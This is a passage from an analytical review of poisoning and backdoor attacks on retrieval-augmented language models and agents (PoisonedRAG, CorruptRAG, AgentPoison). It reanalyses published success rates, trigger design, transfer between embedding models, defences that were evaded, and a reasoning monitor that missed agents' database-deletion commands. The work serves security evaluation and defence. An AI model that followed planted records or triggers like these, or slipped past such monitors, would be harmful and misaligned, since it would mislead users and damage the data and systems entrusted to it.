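| Natural Questions | 52–69% | 85–97% |
| HotpotQA | 60–83% | 84–98% |
| MS MARCO | 55–69% | 85–96% |

The search returned the planted passage for nearly every question under both attacks, so CorruptRAG's improvement came from the generation condition, that is, from what the model did after reading the passage.

CorruptRAG withstood correct passages better than single-passage PoisonedRAG did. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added such passages as a defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only to about 80%. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, which contain no commands.

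*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another single-passage attack, with an ASR of 61% to 91% on four small open models. But its main experiments are a much easier test of retrieval, because the Natural Questions store had at most 127 clean passages instead of 2.7 million, and even the largest of the three stores had only 9,139.

### Replications with more true passages

The most thorough replication is RAG Security Bench, a benchmark of 13 attacks from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). Black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 62% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, well below the original 88% to 97%, even though planted passages again made up 96% of the top five retrieved passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of model, but that cannot fully explain it, because the CorruptRAG experiments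 measured 69% for PoisonedRAG on the same model with a single passage. The choice of questions and the scoring probably matter too.

More importantly, the benchmark adds two enlarged knowledge bases, with extra passages that support the correct answer. The table gives results for Natural Questions. The CorruptRAG column shows the version of that attack that succeeded more often in the enlarged knowledge bases. In these tests, the benchmark used several planted passages per question for both attacks.

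| Store | PoisonedRAG: planted share of top five | PoisonedRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG: planted share of top five | CorruptRAG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| More true passages | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Many more true passages | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

True passages help in two ways, which the table does not separate. They push planted passages out of the top five, and they give the model evidence against the planted passages that remain. The second effect must occur with PoisonedRAG, because its ASR fell by more than four fifths between the first two rows while the planted share only halved. CorruptRAG's ASR fell less at each step, as it did in its own paper.

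Many real stores probably resemble the enlarged ones for some questions and the original for others. A company's holiday policy may appear in a dozen documents, while the date of a particular contract may appear in only one.

### Do newer models resist better?

Korn's experiment came closest to a direct test on a newer model. It used GPT-5 mini and the full Natural Questions store, with one planted passage per question and a *K* of 10. Korn kept only the 921 questions for which an ordinary search returned a passage with the correct answer. The two conditions planted either a CorruptRAG passage or an ordinary false passage that was not tuned for retrieval, which could stand in for an honest mistake in the store.

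Korn compared four systems built on the same model. Plain retrieval searches once and answers. The agent can search again before answering. The debate system gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, and the copies exchange arguments. The recursive system writes code to work through about 2,600 passages on the topic.

| System | Ordinary false passage: ASR overall | Ordinary false passage: ASR once retrieved | CorruptRAG: ASR |
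|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 33% | 52% | 83% |
| Agent | 11% | 17% | 46% |
| Debate | 34% | 53% | 52% |
| Recursive | 19% | 19% | 27% |

With plain retrieval, the search returned the ordinary false passage for about 61.5% of questions. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when the passage was retrieved, which implies an overall success rate of 32%, close to the measured 33%. The CorruptRAG passage was retrieved nearly every time, but Korn estimates that this explains only 18 of the 50 percentage points between the two attacks' success rates, and that the other 32 came from how the passage affected the model once it was in the prompt.

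On this evidence, newer models are not reliably better at handling a false passage when true ones are present. GPT-5 mini gave the attacker's answer 83% of the time in the plain system, even though it had twice as many passages to read as GPT-4o did in the CorruptRAG experiments, where the rate was about the same (85%). The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differed. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, so a stronger current model may do better.

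The design of the system mattered much more. The agent nearly halved CorruptRAG's success rate, but its median response time was 11 seconds, compared with 6 for plain retrieval. The recursive system did best but took about 80 seconds, and some of its advantage may come from having thousands of true passages to dilute one false one. The debate system's results are hard to interpret because it failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack.

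Korn also found that questions with short answers tended to be vulnerable in all four systems, while attacks on questions with longer, multi-part answers failed more often. Researchers usually test short factual questions, so their results may overstate the danger for other kinds of question.

Related studies of conflicting evidence, which did not use PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG, found that stronger models usually do better but still do not do well. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models, and the best accuracy on conflicts caused by misinformation was 61.5%. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning models under most kinds of conflict, yet GPT-5.1 still lost 43 points when the conflict was factual.

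*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gave GPT-4o three passages on each of 74 questions that it had already answered correctly without any. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 38% of cases when none of the passages was deliberately false, perhaps because the automatically chosen passages were incomplete. The rate was 42% when one passage was false and 57% when all three were. The difference between no false passages and one is about three questions.

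Resistance also varies between companies' models. Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared ten models and found Claude much more resistant than the rest. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude kept their own answer most often when a document contradicted it, while Gemini was closer to open-weight models. This kind of resistance requires the model to already know the answer, so it doesn't help with questions about a company's private records. A model that relies too heavily on its memory will also ignore documents that correct it.

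A model that accepts a false passage may not warn the user. When tested on recognising conflicts, the models in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) flagged contradictions between retrieved documents more than 89.8% of the time. But in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, the most common failure was to adopt the document's claim without registering any conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. In Korn's plain system, only about 3% to 4% of responses to the CorruptRAG attack both gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction, after correction for errors in the automatic scoring.

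## AgentPoison: a backdoor designed to be retrieved

AgentPoison is an in-context backdoor attack on agents that look up past examples. Chen, Xiang and colleagues released it in July 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that December. The attacker plants a few poisoned examples in the agent's store and uses a trigger that makes the search return them. Requests without the trigger should still retrieve genuine examples, so the agent otherwise works normally.

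Unlike BadChain's trigger, AgentPoison's also has to make the search return the poisoned examples. In tests on three agents, the search returned only poisoned examples for about 81% of requests with the trigger. The tests recorded a harmful final result for about 63% of requests with the trigger, although some of those results probably had other causes. Both rates apply only when the trigger is already in the request, which is the hardest part for an attacker to arrange.

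### A region of its own for the trigger

Each poisoned record in AgentPoison pairs an ordinary request, with the trigger added, with a solution that serves the attacker. The search compares new requests only with the request in each record.

Chen and colleagues wanted requests with the trigger to have embeddings close to one another, whatever else the user was asking, and far from those of ordinary requests. The nearest neighbours of a request with the trigger are then the poisoned records, while an ordinary request still has genuine ones.

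Suppose a hospital assistant retrieves two records per request (*K* = 2), and its store holds two planted records among hundreds of genuine ones. The scores below are invented.

| Stored record | Request without the trigger | Same request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Closest genuine record | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second-closest genuine record | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First planted record | 0.31 | 0.93 |
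| Second planted record | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The assistant reads two genuine records unless the request contains the trigger, in which case it reads only the two planted ones. The rest of the request then has little effect on which records are retrieved, so the same two planted records can work for any triggered request, whereas PoisonedRAG needed separate passages for each question.

The attack was also designed so that the retrieved examples would lead the model to take the attacker's chosen action, and so that a request with the trigger would read naturally enough to avoid suspicion.

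Chen and colleagues dropped the aims one at a time to see which mattered. Without the aim of keeping triggered requests away from ordinary ones, the share of requests that retrieved only poisoned examples fell from 80.0% to 57.4% on the driving agent, from 65.5% to 25.5% on the question-answering agent and from 98.9% to 65.6% on the health-record agent. Dropping the aim of keeping triggered requests close together lowered the rates less, to 63.0%, 38.6% and 82.0%. These drops are good evidence that the attack works for the reason its designers give.

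### How realistic the assumptions are

The attacker needs to add records to the store, get the trigger into a request and inspect the embedding model. Some of these are much easier than others.

Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could gain access to the store if an outside company hosts the agent's memory, or if the agent relies on an unverified source such as Wikipedia. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, also treats a store with several writers as the realistic case, because many systems take in wikis, crawled web pages or documents from users. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) argues that planting text in a store may be difficult in real deployments, though it proposes a rival attack that tampers with the retriever instead.

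Both views can be right about different stores. Anyone can try to edit Wikipedia, which supplies the question-answering agent's passages, but the public cannot edit a car's driving history or a hospital's log of past database queries. However, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can sometimes get harmful records into a shared memory just by sending the agent requests.

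Getting the trigger into someone else's request is harder. Chen and colleagues measure what happens once the trigger is there but do not explain how an attacker would put it there. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, call this kind of tampering "rarely feasible in realistic, open-domain settings", and Dong and colleagues raise the same objection. Both groups were promoting attacks that need no trigger, but the objection is sound. The driving agent's requests, for example, consist largely of readings on the car's speed and nearby objects, so an attacker would have to alter the software that writes them or get a passenger to say the trigger.

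An attacker who is also a user can type the trigger. For example, a hospital employee might use it to make the agent delete records it would otherwise protect. If the agent would delete the records on request, the employee wouldn't need a backdoor.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) re-tested the attack with and without the trigger. The search returned at least one poisoned entry for every request that contained the trigger, but for only 25% of requests that did not. An attacker who cannot control the request would therefore lose most of the attack's reach. The 25% figure also makes the attack harder to hide, because ordinary requests are not supposed to retrieve any poisoned entries. Gowda's version of the attack may differ from the original in ways that affect the 25% figure.

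The assumption that the attacker can inspect the embedding model may be the easiest to meet in practice, although *TriShieldRAG* treats it as requiring far more access than planting text does. Companies often reuse public models to avoid the expense of training their own, as *Backdoor in the Loop* points out, but the attacker still has to know or guess which model the agent uses. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues trained their own embedding models on data the agent's developers had published. A car company might well keep such data private.

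According to *MIRAGE*, the attacker must also know roughly what topics users ask about. This is fairly easy when the agent is specialised, since nearly everyone who uses a health-record agent asks about health records.

### Driving, question answering and health records

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three existing agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements from past driving experiences. The second answers yes/no questions from StrategyQA using ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records.

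| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the store holds | 23,000 past experiences | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 700 past tasks |
| Poisoned items | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Poisoned items relative to store size | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.29% |
| Test requests | 250 | 229 | 100 |
| Target action | Plan a sudden stop | Mention the trigger in its reasoning | State in its reasoning that it will delete a patient's data |
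| Final effect | Planned path strays too far from the correct one | Wrong or unhelpful answer | Command to delete the database |

None of these effects is an accident or a loss of data. The driving measure compares the car's planned path over the next three seconds with the correct path. A deletion command does damage only if the agent has permission to delete data, and an agent that just answers questions about records doesn't need that permission.

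The poisoned examples also differed between agents. For question answering and health records, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct solution with a harmful one. For driving, they took genuine examples in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger. Someone checking whether the stored decisions were sensible would find nothing wrong with those records, but the model could still learn to associate the trigger with stopping and stop when it shouldn't.

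The health-record agent normally starts with only four past tasks in memory and adds more as it works. Chen and colleagues enlarged the memory to 700 tasks because almost all the attacks they were comparing succeeded on the small one. This was sensible for comparing attacks, but it left the easiest case for an attacker out of the main results. Two planted records added to four genuine ones make up a third of the memory, and a search that returns several records may include a planted one even if it is a poor match. A newly installed agent may therefore be vulnerable to attacks much cruder than AgentPoison.

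### What the four rates count

Chen and colleagues report three attack success rates and one measure of normal performance:

- **ASR-r**, for retrieval, is the share of test requests for which every retrieved example is poisoned.
- **ASR-a**, for action, is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action.
- **ASR-t**, for the whole attack, is the share of all test requests that end in the final effect.
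- **Benign accuracy** is the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly.

The rule for ASR-r is strict because some agents filter what they retrieve. The driving agent, for example, uses a language model to pick the most relevant of the retrieved experiences, and the model could pick a genuine one if any were present. Chen and colleagues add that poisoning every retrieved example would also get around defences that process each example separately and then combine the results. That follows if such a defence has no genuine examples to use, but they did not test it.

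The health-record store contained only two poisoned items, so under the strict rule a search that returned three or more examples could never count as a success. Since the measured rate was nearly 100%, the agent must have retrieved only one or two. Chen and colleagues do not state *K*, so it is hard to predict how well the attack would work against an agent that retrieves ten.

### Results by agent

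Each agent ran with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The driving agent used a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the other two agents used the 70-billion-parameter version. Each language model ran with two types of embedding model, one trained separately and one trained together with a language model, which gives four settings per agent and 12 in all. The table averages each agent's four settings.

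| Agent | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy with a poisoned store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Health records | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 53.8% | 55.8% |

Across all 12 settings, Chen and colleagues report an average ASR-r of 81.2%, ASR-a of 59.4% and ASR-t of 62.6%. The individual results in the published version average to within 0.1 points of these figures and are the same as in the July 2024 preprint.

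The choice of language model made little difference to retrieval, because the search happens before the model reads anything. It strongly affected how often the agent then produced the target action, a rate that averaged 59.4% but varied widely by task. On health records, GPT-3.5 produced the target action after 97.9% and 91.7% of successful retrievals, depending on the embedding model, while Llama 3 did so after only 21.5% and 7.7%. On driving, the order was reversed, with about 67% for GPT-3.5 and 94% for the fine-tuned Llama.

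In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of at least 80% "on each agent", and the *AgentPoison* project page repeats the figure. Only the driving and health-records agents reached that average, and only for retrieval. The question-answering agent averaged 63.8% for retrieval. The highest success rate for the final effect in any one setting was 72.5%. Chen and colleagues are more careful in the introduction, where they report 82% for retrieval and 63% for the whole attack.

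The abstract also gives the share of poisoned items as below 0.1%. That is true of the driving and question-answering stores, but two poisoned items in the store of 700 make up nearly 0.3%.

The reported average drop in benign accuracy was 0.74 percentage points, but this figure counts any gain as zero. With gains included, the average change was only 0.03 points. The largest drop was 4.0 points, for question answering with Llama 3. The health-record agent's accuracy rose in three of its four settings, by up to 3.3 points, probably by chance, because the test set had only about 100 requests.

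### Harmful results without the target action

In eight of the 12 settings, ASR-t was higher than ASR-r multiplied by ASR-a. That would be impossible if every harmful result had come about in the expected way, with the search returning only poisoned examples, the agent producing the target action, and the final effect following from it.

The biggest discrepancy came from the health-record agent with Llama 3 and the jointly trained embedding model. The search returned only poisoned examples 96.7% of the time, and the target action followed in 7.7% of those cases, so at most about 7% of requests met both conditions. Yet 68.9% of requests ended in a deletion command. An agent is unlikely to delete a database by accident, so the poisoned examples probably caused most of these deletion commands. Llama 3 may have copied the command from the examples without first writing the sentence that counts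 as the target action. If so, ASR-a greatly understates how often this model followed the examples.

GPT-3.5 did the opposite on the same task. It nearly always wrote that it would delete the data, but it issued the command for only 58.3% and 53.7% of requests. A monitor that read only the agent's reasoning would have missed many of Llama 3's deletions and raised many alarms about deletions that GPT-3.5 never attempted.

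Ordinary mistakes are a likelier explanation with the question-answering agent, where the final effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer. Even with no attack, this agent failed on an average of 43.8% of questions, while its ASR-t was 68.5%. If the measure counts every wrong answer, the attack accounts for only about 25 percentage points of the ASR-t.

Partial retrieval could also contribute. A search that returns one poisoned and one genuine example does not count as a success under ASR-r, but the poisoned example may still influence the agent.

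Chen and colleagues call 62.6% a very high rate because the agents have built-in safety filters. This seems fair for the health-record agent, but a comparison with the question-answering agent's normal error rate would have been more informative.

### A single poisoned example

With one poisoned example in the store and a trigger longer than one token, the average ASR-r was 62.0%. With a one-token trigger and 32 poisoned examples, the ASR-r was 79.0%. Chen and colleagues describe these results together, as if the attack did well with one example *and* a one-token trigger, but the paper gives no separate result for that combination. The project page lists a success rate of 60% or more for it but does not describe a test.

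Both tests probably covered only the driving agent, because benign accuracy stayed at 90% or higher and neither of the other agents was ever that accurate. The 62.0% is still striking, because one item in a store of 23,000 is about 0.004%. It would mean that an operator cannot rely on a large store for protection, much as Zou and colleagues found with false passages. But the planted item can be all that the agent retrieves only if the agent retrieves one item. An agent that retrieved five would have read at least four genuine examples as well, and this test does not show what it would have done.

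### Altered triggers

Because people mistype and software may edit a request before the search, Chen and colleagues changed the trigger in the request while leaving the poisoned examples as they were. The table shows ASR-r. The rates for the unaltered trigger come from the main tests with GPT-3.5 and the separately trained embedding model.

| Trigger in the request | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
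|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Three random letters added | 46.9% | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| One word added | 78.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 66.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% |

Adding a word to the trigger made little difference on driving or health records. On driving, stray letters weakened the attack more than an extra word did, probably because they can change how the embedding model splits the trigger into tokens, but ASR-t fell only from 56.8% to 45.0%.

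Rewording can replace every word of the trigger, but the search still returned only poisoned examples for 66% to 88% of requests with reworded triggers. The embedding model must therefore have been responding partly to the trigger's meaning, so blocking one exact phrase would be a weak defence. Accidental activation is also more plausible, because a user could happen to write something with a similar meaning, though nobody seems to have measured how often that would happen.

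Oddly, every alteration raised retrieval on the question-answering agent by at least 19 points, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The agent's benign accuracy was also about 50% to 52% in these tests, compared with 65.7% in the main ones. Altering the trigger cannot affect requests that don't contain it, so something else in the set-up must have changed. The driving and health-record figures show no such jump and are safer to rely on.

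### Triggers on other embedding models

The white-box assumption would matter less if a trigger designed for one embedding model also worked on others. Chen and colleagues designed a trigger for each of five public models and tested it on the other four, and also on an OpenAI model that outsiders can use but not inspect. They report that the triggers generally transferred well on all three agents, and better between models with similar training.

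AgentPoison argues that triggers transfer between embedding models because they give a request an unusual meaning, which will probably also be unusual for another model trained on similar text. Triggers transfer better between similar models, which fits this explanation. This transfer suggests that an attacker could design a trigger on a public model and use it against an agent whose embedding model is secret.

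Chen and colleagues present these results as heat maps without averages, so it is less clear how much weaker the attack becomes. They also list the attack's need for access to the embedding model as a limitation, which suggests that transfer is imperfect. None of the six models is newer than 2023, and an embedding model trained on very different text, such as one company's technical documents, might map the same trigger to a region that ordinary queries also occupy.

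## How jailbreak and chain-of-thought methods compare once retrieval is involved

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison alongside four earlier attacks, treating each as a different way to choose the trigger. They used the same agents throughout and let each method plant only a very small number of records. The comparison therefore shows how triggers made for other purposes perform when they have to work through retrieval.

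With the earlier methods, all the examples an agent retrieved were poisoned for 20% to 58% of requests on average, compared with 81% for AgentPoison. The earlier methods caused final harm at rates much closer to AgentPoison's, partly because the tests counted some of the agents' ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

### The methods in the comparison

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) and AutoDAN are optimisation-based jailbreaks from 2023 that automatically search for text that gets past a model's refusals. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN in a paper of that name. GCG's text usually looks like gibberish, while AutoDAN's reads like ordinary language. In a normal jailbreak the model reads all of the attacker's text, so neither method accounts for how a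 search engine would rank it.

BadChain's triggers suit prompts that already contain the poisoned examples. The fourth method, corpus poisoning, attacks search systems by planting passages meant to match many different requests.

### Averages over the 12 settings

The averages below are computed from the published results for all 12 settings. Chen and colleagues give averages only for AgentPoison. ASR-r measures how often the agent retrieves only poisoned examples, ASR-a how often it takes the target action after such a retrieval, and ASR-t how often the attack achieves its final effect.

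| Method | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 50% | 39% | 63% |
| BadChain | 27% | 47% | 42% | 62% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 48% | 44% | 61% |
| Corpus poisoning | 58% | 47% | 49% | 60% |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 59% | 63% | 66% |

With no attack, the agents' average accuracy was also 66%, so AgentPoison was the only method that left normal performance intact on average.

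AgentPoison leads GCG by 61 percentage points at retrieval but by only 23 at the final effect. AgentPoison's rate falls after retrieval because the model sometimes ignores the poisoned examples or fails to carry the action through. GCG's rate nearly doubles, so some of its harmful results must follow searches that did not return only poisoned examples.

### One result worked through

Take GCG on the driving agent, with GPT-3.5 and the separately trained embedding model. The search returned only poisoned examples for 18.5% of requests, and the agent then decided on a sudden stop in 76.1% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives

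$$0.185 \times 0.761 \approx 0.14$$

so about 14% of requests followed the attacker's intended route as far as the target action. Yet 37.8% of requests ended with the car's planned path too far from the correct one. At least 24 percentage points of the "success" must have come about in some other way.

Ordinary mistakes and partial retrieval may again explain some of the difference. The trigger is also part of the request, so the model reads it even when the search returns nothing harmful. GCG's trigger was designed to push the model towards the target action, and could do so without any harmful retrieved text. The AutoDAN triggers that Chen and colleagues print as examples read like plain orders to the agent, which makes this direct effect plausible.

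The published rates don't separate these causes, but in all 12 settings GCG's ASR-t was higher than the product of its ASR-r and ASR-a.

### How much of the harm is background error

Background error is the rate at which an agent would produce the "harmful" result without an attack. *FuncPoison* (2025), which attacks the same driving agent with a different method, gives a rough idea of its size. With no attack, 15.5% of runs counted as successful attacks under a rule that included any collision or any deviation of more than 3 metres from the reference path. When the limit was 6 metres, the figure was 2.5%. The background error in the AgentPoison tests depends on the limit that Chen and colleagues set.

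At the higher error rate, 15.5% of the requests outside GCG's intended route would go wrong anyway. That would raise the total from 14% to about 27%, still about 10 points short of the measured 37.8%. Background error would then explain much of the gap on driving, but probably not all of it.

The end-to-end attack success rate (ASR-t) is hardest to interpret for the question-answering agent. It counts wrong or unhelpful answers, which the agent often gives even without an attack. The clearest case is BadChain with Llama 3 and the jointly trained embedding model. For 1.2% of requests, the search returned only poisoned examples, and none of those requests led to the target action, yet ASR-t was 45.1%. The same agent got 49.0% of questions wrong without an attack, so there is no sign that the attack had any effect.

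The agent's normal failures raise every method's score, but proportionally they raise the weakest methods' scores most. On question answering, AgentPoison's average ASR-t is less than one and a half times GCG's 47.4%. Subtracting the agent's normal failure rate leaves about 25 points for AgentPoison and 4 for GCG, a much larger relative difference.

Subtracting the normal failure rate from ASR-t gives only a rough estimate of an attack's effect. In one question-answering setting, AutoDAN's ASR-t was 22.7%, below the normal failure rate of 49.0%. The attack is unlikely to have roughly halved the agent's failure rate, so either the scoring must have left out some wrong answers or the test conditions must have differed.

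A better approach is to run each task twice. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, ran each task once with an empty memory and once with a poisoned one, using the same random seeds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent behaved safely in the clean run and did what the attacker wanted in the poisoned run. This rule excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

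### Why triggers that work in a prompt fail in a search

A weak trigger does not reliably bring the poisoned items into the top-*K* results. Even if the examples attached to it are persuasive, they seldom reach the model, or they reach it alongside genuine ones.

The driving agent gives the best evidence for this explanation. Averaged over its four settings, ASR-a was 79% for GCG, 74% for BadChain and 80% for AgentPoison, so the choice of trigger hardly mattered once the model was given only poisoned examples. ASR-r was 19%, 39% and 81%, so nearly all of the difference between the methods arose during retrieval.

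A trigger inside a fixed prompt only has to be recognisable. In a search, the embedding reflects the whole request, so a short odd phrase may barely change it, leaving the request close to genuine records on the same subject.

The invented hospital assistant from earlier retrieves two records per request. A weak trigger might lower the scores of the two closest genuine records only slightly, to 0.80 and 0.74, and raise those of the two planted records to 0.77 and 0.69. The assistant would then read one genuine record and one planted record. ASR-r would count this as a failure, although the planted record reached the model. With AgentPoison's trigger, both planted records scored above 0.9 and the genuine ones fell below 0.5.

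This example also shows the limits of the explanation, because a weak trigger may do harm without filling the prompt with poisoned records. The health-record results suggest that this happened often. With GPT-3.5 and the separately trained embedding model, the records GCG retrieved were all poisoned for 9.4% of requests, yet 45.8% of requests ended in a command to delete the database, a rate unlikely to be background error.

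The health-record figures for ASR-a also seem inconsistent with its definition. In one setting, AutoDAN's ASR-r was 13.1%, or about 13 of the roughly 100 test requests. Even one target action among those 13 requests would give an ASR-a of about 8%, but the reported figure is 1.6%. Unless each request ran several times, the ASR-a column must use a larger set of requests than the definition allows. This makes little difference for AgentPoison, which retrieved only poisoned records almost every time. For the other methods, the health-record results can't show how well the examples worked once retrieved.

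On question answering, the average ASR-a was lower for GCG (29%) and BadChain (30%) than for AgentPoison (43%), so retrieval may not have been the only difference. But in two of the four settings, BadChain's ASR-a was calculated from fewer than ten successful retrievals. In the other two, BadChain was close to AgentPoison, with 65.2% compared to AgentPoison's 73.6% in one and 23.1% compared to 22.5% in the other.

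Zhang, Xin and colleagues provide separate support in RAG Security Bench, which compares AgentPoison with two other trigger-based attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, when used to make a system refuse to answer. The retrieval score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of retrieved text that was planted with the share of planted text that was retrieved.

| Attack, on Natural Questions | Retrieval score | ASR |
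|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 1.00 | 99% |
| BadRAG | 0.37 | 35% |
| Phantom | 0.00 | 0% |

An attack's success rate closely follows its retrieval score. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more passages supporting the correct answers, AgentPoison's retrieval score fell to 0.09 and its success rate to 5%. The same trigger can therefore work well in one store and poorly in another. The result is a little surprising because AgentPoison is supposed to move requests away from all genuine passages, so extra passages about the original question should make little difference. In this version of the attack, the trigger evidently did not move requests far enough.

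Retrieval isn't always enough for an attack to succeed, either. In the same benchmark, AgentPoison has a perfect retrieval score but a success rate of zero on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

### How fair the comparison is

The methods had different goals. Chen and colleagues used GCG to search for a trigger that would make the model produce the target action, without trying to get the poisoned examples retrieved. They first did the same with AutoDAN, but it did badly, so they added a retrieval goal. BadChain and corpus poisoning kept their original goals.

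AutoDAN's average ASR-r was 48%, compared with GCG's 20%. The two methods differ in other ways, but GCG might well have done better if it had also been adapted for retrieval. The comparison supports the claim that unadapted jailbreak methods do poorly at retrieval. It doesn't show that automatic text search is unsuited to the problem, since AgentPoison also relies on such a search and differs mainly in what it searches for.

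It is also no criticism of BadChain that its triggers retrieve badly, since its designers never meant them to face a search.

Chen and colleagues kept the number of planted records low because the methods became harder to tell apart as it rose. The advantage of a specially designed trigger therefore shrinks when an attacker can plant more records, and someone who can write freely to the store may do nearly as well with a cruder method.

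AgentPoison had the highest ASR-r in all 12 settings, but other methods sometimes beat it at later stages. In five settings, at least one had a higher ASR-a. GCG reached 76.1% against AgentPoison's 68.5% on driving with GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN reached 41.3% against AgentPoison's 22.5% on question answering with Llama 3.

Another method had a greater final effect than AgentPoison in only one test. On health records with Llama 3 and the separately trained embedding model, corpus poisoning reached 72.1%, while AgentPoison and BadChain tied at 65.6%. The test had about 100 requests, so the 6.5-point difference could easily be chance. The tie is harder to dismiss. Every retrieved record was poisoned in 31.1% of requests with BadChain and in all requests with AgentPoison, which shows that a method with far worse retrieval can sometimes do as much damage.

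### Perplexity filtering and rephrasing

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act on the user's request before the search. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable wording, and the other uses a language model to rephrase the whole request. The table shows ASR-t. The undefended rates come from the main tests with GPT-3.5 and the separately trained embedding model, and the defence tests probably used the same setting.

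| Agent and method | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: GCG | 37.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Driving: BadChain | 44.0% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| Driving: AgentPoison | 56.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| Question answering: GCG | 38.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Question answering: BadChain | 52.9% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Question answering: AgentPoison | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.0% |

The filter worked best against GCG, whose gibberish is easy to spot. Part of the resulting drop in driving errors may have nothing to do with the attack, because blocking a request also prevents errors the attack didn't cause. BadChain's rare phrases consist of real words and mostly got past the filter in the driving task. AgentPoison's triggers were designed to read naturally, and Chen and colleagues found that requests containing them were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones by perplexity.

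Neither defence helped against AgentPoison on question answering. The slight rises are probably noise, though the retrieval rate under rephrasing was 94.4%, up from 65.5% in the main test. The same unexplained jump appeared on this agent when Chen and colleagues changed only the trigger.

AgentPoison concludes from these results that its attack is resilient to both defences. The main comparison leaves out the health-record agent, however, and the appendix shows that rephrasing worked much better there. It cut ASR-r from 98.9% to 34.0% and ASR-t from 58.3% to 17.0%. The agent's accuracy on requests without the trigger was 75.1%, no worse than in the main test. Rephrasing therefore looks useful for this agent, although an ASR-t of 17% is still far too high for one with access to patient records.

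The trigger's wording probably explains the difference between the agents. A model that rewrites a request to make it clearer tends to drop a phrase that doesn't fit. The average perplexity of requests containing the trigger was 15 on driving, 77 on question answering and 505 on health records. These figures are only a loose guide, because driving requests and medical questions differ in style.

This also fits the earlier finding that retrieval on health records stayed high in a test that reworded only the trigger and deliberately preserved its meaning. A defender who rewrites the whole request has no reason to keep a phrase that seems to have no purpose. None of these tests let the attacker design a new trigger with the rephrasing in mind, so the 17% does not measure performance against an adaptive attack.

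### Examples in the prompt against records in memory

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) tested several kinds of attack on agents built with 13 language models. Its memory poisoning attack plants harmful plans in the agent's memory without access to the embedding model. Its "plan-of-thought" backdoor adapts BadChain to an agent's plans and puts the poisoned examples directly into the developer's instructions, so they don't need to be retrieved. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tools.

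The backdoor's average success rate was 42%, compared with 8% for memory poisoning, and it did better on 9 of the 13 models. The need for retrieval could explain the gap, but so could the backdoor's trigger, which the memory attack lacks. The benchmark's metrics don't include a retrieval rate, so the 8% might mean that the search seldom returned the planted plans, or that the models read them but didn't follow them.

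The averages also combine very different results. The backdoor succeeded on 100% of tasks with GPT-4o and 8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some models could barely operate as agents. Mixtral 8x7B completed none of the ordinary tasks, and the average completion rate was 29%. Unlike background error, this weakness lowers the measured attack success rate, because an agent that can't use its own tools will rarely use the attacker's.

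The benchmark also tested rephrasing against direct prompt injection, in which the attack text is in the user's own request. The attack's average success rate fell from 78% to 57%, but with GPT-4o it rose from 55.5% to 62.5%. Rephrasing is evidently not a general defense. It works when the rewritten request loses the part the attack depends on, and a clear instruction is much more likely to survive rewriting than a strange phrase.

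### A common test on newer models

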